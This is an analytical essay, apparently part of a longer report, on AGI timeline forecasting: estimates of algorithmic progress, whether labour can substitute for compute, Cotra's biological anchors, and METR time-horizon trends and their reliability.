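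In 2025, Nesov doubted that reinforcement learning would create new abilities. He cited a study in which the trained models did better than the original models when allowed only a few attempts at each problem, but worse once both were allowed more than a certain number, which ranged from 8 to 400. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at finding answers they could already find occasionally. If so, it could never take a model far beyond what it had learned from text.

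Results since then, such as the rapid gains on FrontierMath, make a low ceiling unlikely, at least in mathematics and programming. Developers evidently found enough useful data for these subjects, although larger base models probably contributed too, so the results don't show how much reinforcement learning achieved alone. Generated data is a weaker substitute in work such as managing a business, where no program can check the result. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to slow progress on such work than to stop training compute from growing, and a forecast that counts only FLOP would miss that slowdown.

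### Chosen slowdowns

Developers and governments can also slow AI progress on purpose. *AI in 2030* names tight regulation as one of the most credible reasons for compute growth to fall below its trend. In 2026, developers paused some training, New York imposed a moratorium on data centres, and Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for government control before any intelligence explosion.

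If all progress stopped for a month, every later milestone would arrive a month later. But if a developer paused only its training runs, researchers could continue other work and new chips would keep arriving. A company whose compute grows 4x a year would have about 12% more compute after a month, so it could make up part of the lost time when training resumed.

Permanent limits on growth have larger effects than short pauses. In the running example, effective compute grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. A rule that cut the growth of training compute from 4x to 3x a year would reduce this by 0.12, a loss of about six weeks of progress every year. After five years, AI would be almost seven months behind where it would have been without the rule, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

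The 2026 pauses have had no visible effect on purchases of compute. Anthropic's spending reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI. However, chips delivered in the third quarter were ordered before it began. These figures also can't show whether the pauses made any training run smaller or later.

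A pause in training of a year or more could slow compute purchases too. Developers would still owe rent on the data centres they had leased, while revenue from new models would stop growing. Lenders would have less reason to finance the next round of construction. Because large data centres take years to build, compute growth could stay low well after training resumed.

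## How fast algorithms improve, and whether researchers can replace compute

If compute grows more slowly, better algorithms have to supply more of the progress. The running example assumes algorithms improve 3x a year. Researchers' estimates range from about 2x to 60x, and it is unclear how much of this improvement would continue if compute stopped growing.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much training compute developers need to reach a fixed level of capability. If one model needs 10²⁵ FLOP and a model released a year later does equally well with 2 × 10²⁴, algorithmic progress was 5x that year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites three early estimates that the required compute halves every 16 months (2020), nine months (2022) and eight months (2024), or falls by 1.7x, 2.5x and 2.8x a year. The first two are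 for image recognition. The last comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. Forecasters usually round this last estimate to 3x a year.

Companies rarely train large models with outdated methods, so nobody knows how good a model trained with 2020 methods and 2025 compute would be. Researchers need a further assumption to separate the effects of algorithms from those of compute.

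Whitfill and colleagues infer the rate of algorithmic progress from growth in the time horizon. In their data, 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%, so a horizon that grows 3.3x a year requires effective compute to grow about 14x a year. If training compute supplies 4x of that, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 3.5. This result is sensitive to the 0.45 estimate, since algorithms would have to supply 5x if it were 0.40 and 2.7x if it were 0.50.

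Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. They estimated the effect of compute alone from Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Within each of these families, Meta used the same methods for models of several sizes. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 points. Among frontier models, capability at a given amount of compute rose by 0.297 points a year. Algorithmic progress was therefore

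e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6x a year.

The LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families give 5x and 4x when used alone, but LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x, and the researchers don't know why.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took a series of benchmark scores, found the models that had reached each score with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. This method doesn't require an estimate of what compute contributes. The compute required fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and 57 a year on a weighted average.

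Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and offers a best guess of 10x a year.

| Source | Period | Method | Progress per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Statistical model of pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Growth of the time horizon, minus the effect of compute | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
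| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | Combined benchmark scores, minus the effect of compute | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Least compute needed for each benchmark score | 16x to 57x | 2x to 200x, around an overall guess of 20x |
| Epoch AI | recent | Judgement based on the literature | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The last two ranges are 80% intervals, and the others are 95% intervals or are based on them.

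### Why the estimates differ

Scher measures how fast other developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. These developers know the capability is possible, and can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A developer at the frontier has no better model to copy, so a forecast of AGI should use a lower rate than Scher's. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and got 6x for models at the frontier of capability and 9x for the models that used compute most efficiently at any given time.

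Scher's method is also very sensitive to individual models, and its results range from 2x to 30,000x across benchmark scores. One commenter suspected that the result depended heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that had used compute inefficiently. Without them, the weighted average falls from 57x to 44x, but the median stays at 16x. Newer models may also do better on benchmarks than on real work, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Even so, the commenter predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

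The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an informal figure from Anthropic of 3x a year for post-training. If this and the 3x from pretraining multiply, the total is 9x a year, close to Epoch AI's guess. But Anthropic gave no reasoning for its figure, and there is too little public data on post-training compute to check it.

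The statistical estimates can also be biased if companies with better algorithms tend to use more or less compute than their rivals. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the 2024 estimate much too high or too low.

Agreement between estimates can also be misleading when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists another figure of about 3x, which researchers derived from the falling prices of open models. Those prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training one.

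Faster algorithmic progress does not necessarily soften a compute slowdown. Suppose the growth of training and experiment compute falls from 4x to 1.5x a year. If algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, each estimate of past progress implies a different steady-state ratio λ/β, the percentage growth in efficiency per 1% growth in research input:

| Algorithmic progress before | Implied λ/β | Algorithmic progress afterwards | Overall pace afterwards | Overall pace if algorithms don't depend on compute |
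|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.79 | 1.4x | 29% of before | 61% |
| 6x | 1.29 | 1.7x | 29% | 69% |
| 10x | 1.66 | 2.0x | 29% | 73% |

The "overall pace" is the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude a year. A higher estimate supports an earlier AGI forecast only if algorithms can keep improving without more compute. It also means that past gains in capability took more effective compute than forecasters thought. If AGI is as far beyond today's models as today's models are beyond GPT-4, a higher estimate also increases the orders of magnitude of effective compute needed to reach it.

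### Better data and larger scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart. If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but Epoch AI points out that the two designs are not very different. Epoch offers two explanations.

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that researchers label as "algorithmic" any progress that compute does not explain, and that much of it comes from better training data. Developers used to train on nearly raw web pages, but now filter them heavily and add text written by other models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by comparing the gains from newer model designs with the gains from newer datasets. Data contributed more than model design between 2019 and 2025, though they call it naive to conclude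 that the work on models mattered much less.

If so, researchers could make further progress with limited training compute, for instance by writing better problems for reinforcement learning. They would still need some compute to generate data and test it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that a shortage of data will slow the acceleration of AI research but not stop it.

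The other explanation is that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, reduced it by less than a factor of ten combined.

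They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, the gains are:

| Source of gain, 2012–2023 | Compute saved | Share of total gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352x | 72% |
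| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

This is 2.1x a year. The total is well below the 22,000x that the 2024 paper found for the same period. The transformer also accounts for a much larger share of the gains than the roughly 20% in the 2024 paper.

Under this account, measured progress can continue without new ideas. Suppose a developer keeps training the same type of transformer with ever more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows 63% a year, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer doesn't grow. If training compute grows 4.1x a year, the 63% figure implies that the gain rises with compute to the power 0.35. If compute growth then falls to 1.5x a year, the measured gain falls to 15% a year. More researchers could not restore the old rate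 just by improving their experiments. They would have to find new algorithms that save compute at the sizes developers can afford.

The extrapolation spans a very wide range of compute. The largest experiments used around 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs less than 10¹⁷, about five orders of magnitude below the runs of 2023. Better tuning might have helped the LSTMs at larger sizes. The analysis also ends in 2023 and leaves out post-training. Epoch AI adds that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. The experiments are therefore evidence that progress depends somewhat on scale, but they don't show that most of today's progress does.

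Developers may also need large experiments to find such algorithms. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test. A researcher who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones.

### What tenfold labour would achieve

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that wants the same research output at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per worker. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Economists usually write research effort, R, as

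R = [α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where L is labour, E is experiment compute and α is the weight of labour. When σ is exactly 1, this becomes L^α × E^(1−α), the form that Whitfill and colleagues use.

Suppose L and E both start at 1, with equal weights. Labour then rises to 10 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort is 1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.8. Ten times the labour has not even doubled the effort. The table gives the result for other values:

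| σ | 10x labour | 1,000x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

With ten times as much labour, the results for σ = 0.5 and σ = 2.58 differ by a factor of only 2.5, but the gap grows to a factor of about 165 with a thousand times as much. The value of σ therefore matters much more for an intelligence explosion than for the first few years of partial automation.

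The value of σ also determines how a compute slowdown affects research in the long run. Suppose experiment compute grows 1.5x a year and effective research labour, human and artificial, grows 5x. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the slower-growing input, compute, at 1.5x a year. If σ is above 1, it eventually grows 5x. If σ is exactly 1 and the weight of labour is 0.67, it grows 3.4x. With a λ/β of 0.95, algorithms would improve 1.5x, 4.6x and 3.2x a year in these three cases. The closer σ is to 1, the longer research takes to settle at these rates.

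The values 0.67 and 0.95 are Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for OpenAI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar weight, 0.7, because labour accounts for around 70% of spending on research and development in general. When σ is 1, labour's share of a cost-minimizing company's spending equals its weight in the formula.

OpenAI's present spending doesn't fit a labour weight of two-thirds. If half of the $50 billion it plans to spend on compute in 2026 goes to research, and each of its 7,400 employees costs an assumed $2 million, labour is 37% of the total, even counting every employee as a researcher. With a weight of 0.37, ten times the labour would raise research effort 2.3x instead of 4.7x. A large fall in labour's share would also be evidence against σ being exactly 1, because that value implies a constant share.

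Artificial researchers also need compute to run, so Cunningham and colleagues treat that compute as a separate input from the compute for experiments and training. Suppose a developer gets ten times the labour by using half its experiment compute to run artificial researchers. With equal weights, research effort falls to 0.95 of its old level if σ is 0.5, but more than doubles if σ is 1.

### Opposite answers from the same data

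Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If companies use 2% more compute per employee when that ratio is 1% higher, σ is 2.

This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute. But a company with larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This time σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean no amount of extra labour can make up for a lack of experiments.

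The results conflict because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. As the price of compute fell, companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, and companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if labour couldn't replace them.

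Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues later assumed that experiments used nine times as much compute as training. An error in the ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second analysis has no variation in the input whose effect it is meant to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this second estimate could be badly wrong.

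The higher estimate is also unstable. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements. These results vary too much to justify much confidence in either answer.

### Whether compute is a hard limit

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have also borrowed estimates of σ from other industries. In US manufacturing, σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. With equal weights, that value would limit AI research to about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers a developer had. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports estimates equivalent to a σ of 0.45 to 0.87, which imply limits between about 2 and 100 times the present speed. He gives several reasons to expect weaker limits in AI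 research.

- Studies of other industries typically compare cases in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two. Automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude.
- Over longer periods, σ tends to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms find ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might reorganize their work within weeks.
- The studies measure the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one.
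- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.
- Developers could improve AI in several ways, including smaller experiments, better data and better scaffolding. Compute is a hard limit only if it blocks all of them.

Davidson therefore expects σ to be between about 0.83 and 1. Limited compute would then hardly slow an intelligence explosion at first, but could do so once labour had increased by several orders of magnitude.

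A sceptic can reply that experiments that need less compute don't help if only near-frontier ones are informative, because frontier models grow as algorithms become more efficient. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's total supply of compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

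This is a good argument against a limit on the number of experiments, but it doesn't rule out the dependence on training compute that Gundlach and colleagues describe, because training compute grew rapidly throughout those ten years. Epoch AI notes that existing models of an intelligence explosion leave out this dependence and may therefore attribute gains from larger training runs to researchers.

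The two sides' probabilities are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. In Epoch AI's article, which predicts strong compute bottlenecks, the probability of 100,000-fold software progress in a year is about 15%.

Offsetting a compute slowdown takes much less. In the running example, algorithms would have to improve 1.9 times as fast if slower compute growth didn't affect their progress. With equal weights and Davidson's range for σ, ten times the labour would make research about three times as fast at first. Labour would have to keep growing to maintain that speed as ideas got harder to find. If scarce compute also slowed algorithmic progress, algorithms would have to improve 6.5 times as fast, which would take about 40 times the labour at a σ of 1 and about 135 times at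 0.83.

### Experiments that could settle it

Past data can't show what would happen if labour grew rapidly while compute stayed fixed, because developers have always increased both. Suppose algorithms improved 3x a year while a company's research compute grew 3.3x and its staff 1.6x. These figures fit equally well if progress depends only on compute, with a λ/β of 0.92, or only on labour, with a λ/β of 2.3. If compute growth then fell to 1.5x a year and hiring continued as before, algorithms would improve 1.45x a year in the first case and still 3x in the second.

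Theory can't supply the missing number either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but leaves the limits set by compute for experiments and training to later work.

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to get better evidence, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials. A developer could give many teams the same research problem and randomly vary each team's number of researchers and compute budget. If having ten times as many researchers raised output about as much with a small compute budget as with a large one, researchers could replace compute fairly easily. If the extra researchers helped only the teams with large budgets, compute would be the bottleneck.

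It would be hard to get a clear answer from such a trial with human researchers. At equal weights, ten times the labour raises research effort 2.4x if σ is 0.71 and 3.2x if it is 1, a difference that variation between teams could easily hide. A thousand times the labour raises it 4.9x or 32x, respectively. No developer could hire that many people for a trial, but a developer could run that many AI agents, as long as it counted their compute separately from the compute for experiments.

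The developer would also have to test the resulting algorithms in much larger models, since one that does better in small models may lose its advantage as models grow. For the same reason, Epoch AI suggests repeating experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues with more compute. The trial should last long enough for teams to adapt, because researchers who suddenly lose most of their compute may need months to learn to work with less.

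## How far away AGI is on the measured scales

The date of AGI also depends on how far current AI is from the threshold. Forecasters measure that distance in training compute or in capability, usually the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

### Thresholds taken from biology

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which researchers define by its effect on the world rather than by its skills. She considered six hypotheses, three of which are versions of a neural network anchor:

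| Anchor | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a human brain performs while a person grows up |
| Neural network, with a short, medium or long horizon | The model runs on about as much computation as a brain and needs as much data as scaled-up versions of present neural networks would |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes |
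| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution |

The anchors differ by many orders of magnitude. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years. GPT-4's training run used about 20 times as much without producing AGI, so the lifetime anchor is too low if taken literally. Cotra had already given such low values less weight.

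She gave the most weight to the neural network anchors, for which

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of its own experience. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she thought the designs of 2020 were cruder.
- H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback on how well it is doing.
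- K × P^α is the number of such horizons needed for training. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K and α come from research on how data requirements grow with model size.

H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that learns to predict text gets feedback at almost every word. Cotra thought that training with such short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service and routine coding. But transformative AI might also need abilities that evolution selected over generations lasting many years, and training those abilities might require equally slow feedback. Depending on H, her median requirement ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and even the lower figure corresponds to some 30 million years of experience.

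According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and reserved 10% for the possibility that they all greatly underestimate the requirement. She then estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast compute would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. Her median date was 2050.

On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called Cotra's biological anchors method the best available for estimating when transformative AI would arrive, but he saw it as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with foreseeing the gains from scaling and the AI boom, but says a date around the 2050s is no longer plausible.

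Recent growth rates bring the dates much closer even if her compute requirements stay the same. Suppose algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 would then be worth about 10²⁹ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. The following table continues from there at the running example's rates, with any slowdown starting in 2029:

| FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | No slowdown | Compute slows | Compute and algorithms slow |
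|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | spring 2027 | spring 2027 | spring 2027 |
| 10³⁴ | early 2030 | autumn 2030 | summer 2032 |
| 10³⁸ | autumn 2033 | late 2036 | spring 2045 |

If algorithms had instead improved 10x a year, Grok 4 would already have passed 10³¹ FLOP on this measure. Either the short-horizon anchor is too low, or these algorithmic gains don't carry over to the kind of model Cotra had in mind. We therefore can't use the anchors to choose between an AGI forecast for 2027 and one for the 2040s.

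### Gradual automation

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE use the same method to estimate the compute required for AGI, but in both, AI contributes to research before it reaches that level. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes both as dividing research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. The forecaster estimates the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. As AI crosses this gap, it adds to the research labour, which speeds up the remaining progress.

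For example, suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude. At 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, AI would cross it in 3.7 years. Now suppose AI does 20% of research tasks during the first order of magnitude, 40% during the second, 60% during the third and 80% during the fourth, while human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks. If algorithms improve in proportion to the labour on each remaining task, they improve 1.25, 1.67, 2.5 and then 5 times as fast as before, and AI crosses the gap in 2.4 years. The real saving would be smaller, because experiments also need compute and ideas get harder to find.

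Davidson's model gave 2040 for AGI with the values he originally chose. Compute and algorithms have since grown faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the updated model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median values. The new data changed how fast inputs grow in Davidson's model much more than how far they must grow to reach AGI, which still depends on comparisons with the brain.

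### How METR estimates a time horizon

Measured trends let forecasters start from what AI can already do. METR tests AI agents on over a hundred software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. For most of them, it pays skilled people to attempt the task and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. They have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

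The curve that METR fits to the results uses the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
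|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

Most of these figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The figures are based on more than one version of METR's task set, and GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on an earlier version.

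The doubling time depends on the period a forecaster chooses:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3x |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024, according to 80,000 Hours | 4 months | 8x |
| Latest reported estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10x |

From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon doubled about nine times in 42 months, or every 4.6 months. The seven-month rate now looks too slow to describe recent progress, though it could return if the causes of the acceleration were temporary.

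METR's original tasks can no longer measure the strongest models well. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence about whether progress accelerated that winter.

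METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports the 3.6-month doubling time and the result for GPT-6 Astra. In January, Cotra had forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The GPT-6 Astra result is already near the top of what she thought likely.

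METR's update also included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers can therefore still fail at much shorter tasks that depend on judgement.

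### Reliability and real work

AI can handle only much shorter tasks when it has to be reliable. Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability to 27 minutes at 80%, a difference of 3.4 doublings. In METR's formula, that corresponds to a slope, b, of about 0.41. If the same curve held for much shorter tasks, Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of two minutes at 95% reliability and seven seconds at 99%.

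Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50% success is a low bar and that a graph based on it leaves out unreliability, generative AI's main weakness. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. It can't measure the 99% horizon accurately, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If the trends are parallel and horizons double every four months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% would have delayed Opus 4.5's result by 14 months, and requiring 95% would have delayed it by about two and a half years.

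An agent's failures are only partly random. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent several times helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The tasks involve no coordination with others, and they rarely require careful use of a scarce resource or penalize mistakes. If these features make every task easier by the same factor, progress on real work follows the same trend with a delay. If they matter more in long projects, as seems likely for coordination and serious mistakes, the doubling time for real work is also longer.

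AI companies have begun to publish results from real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that AI completes research tasks with 80% reliability only if they would take a person no more than about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his correction for unclear or impossible tasks. Estimates that use benchmark scores to extend METR's trend are 33 to 41 times as high. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed.

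A gap of 33x is five doublings, or 20 months of progress at the recent rate. Naam argues that the gap is also growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these success rates for its agents:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. Agents became much better at long tasks, but these figures suggest they became only a little more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are extrapolations well below the two-hour minimum, and researchers may have given their agents different tasks as the models improved. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that the 50% and 80% horizons keep rising in parallel on real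 work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on a single set of tasks than METR's horizon does, so its growth can be used to check the horizon's doubling time. Naam reports that, among the models METR tested, about five index points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index rises 14 points a year, so the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's estimates.

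OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's own index has accelerated more, though METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

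The public index and METR's horizon agree on the recent trend, so it is less likely that a flaw in one task set produced it. But most benchmarks, like the horizon, are biased towards work that a program can score. A forecaster can also extend the index's trend to 200 points or more, but has no independent way to tell which score corresponds to AGI.

### From a task length to AGI

A time horizon at least has units that forecasters can compare with jobs. They still disagree about how long a task AI must complete before it counts as AGI. The following table starts from a horizon of one 40-hour week in September 2026 and assumes no slowdown:

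| Task length required | Doublings from one week | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.1 | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| 1 year | 5.6 | summer 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 3 years | 7.2 | early 2029 | late 2030 |
| 10 years | 9.0 | autumn 2029 | late 2031 |

Raising the required task length from one month to ten years makes the task 120 times as long but adds only 6.9 doublings, which take 2.3 years at four months each or four years at seven months each. The kind of task matters more than its length. If AI had to do year-long research projects at OpenAI with 80% reliability, the starting point would be Naam's 16 minutes instead of a week, and AI would need 12.9 doublings. It would reach that level in early 2031 at the faster rate and in spring 2034 at the slower one. Both dates assume that reliability on real work improves as fast as METR's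 trend.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about AGI, and that people were wrong to read its trend in software tasks as a forecast for most jobs. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If some necessary skill is 1,000 times behind software, AI needs ten more doublings in that skill, which would take 3.3 years at the faster rate and 5.8 years at the slower one.

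### Whether horizons must grow faster than exponentially

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* normally assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, even before automated research speeds up progress. Its forecasters reason that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date, so they conclude that growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

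Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for n doublings is

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months,

which approaches 40 months as n grows without limit. Starting from September 2026, the horizon would become infinite in early 2030. AI would reach year-long tasks after 18 months instead of 23, and ten-year tasks after 24 months instead of 36. The assumption therefore matters most to forecasters with very long thresholds. It can also offset a slowdown in inputs, because each later doubling would need less additional effective compute.

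Successive doublings could also get easier because someone who can run a one-year project may need few new skills to run a two-year one.

The data don't yet show whether time horizons are growing exponentially or hyperbolically. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Horizons have grown faster since then, as they would on a hyperbola, but a one-time switch to a steeper exponential would look much the same over so few years.

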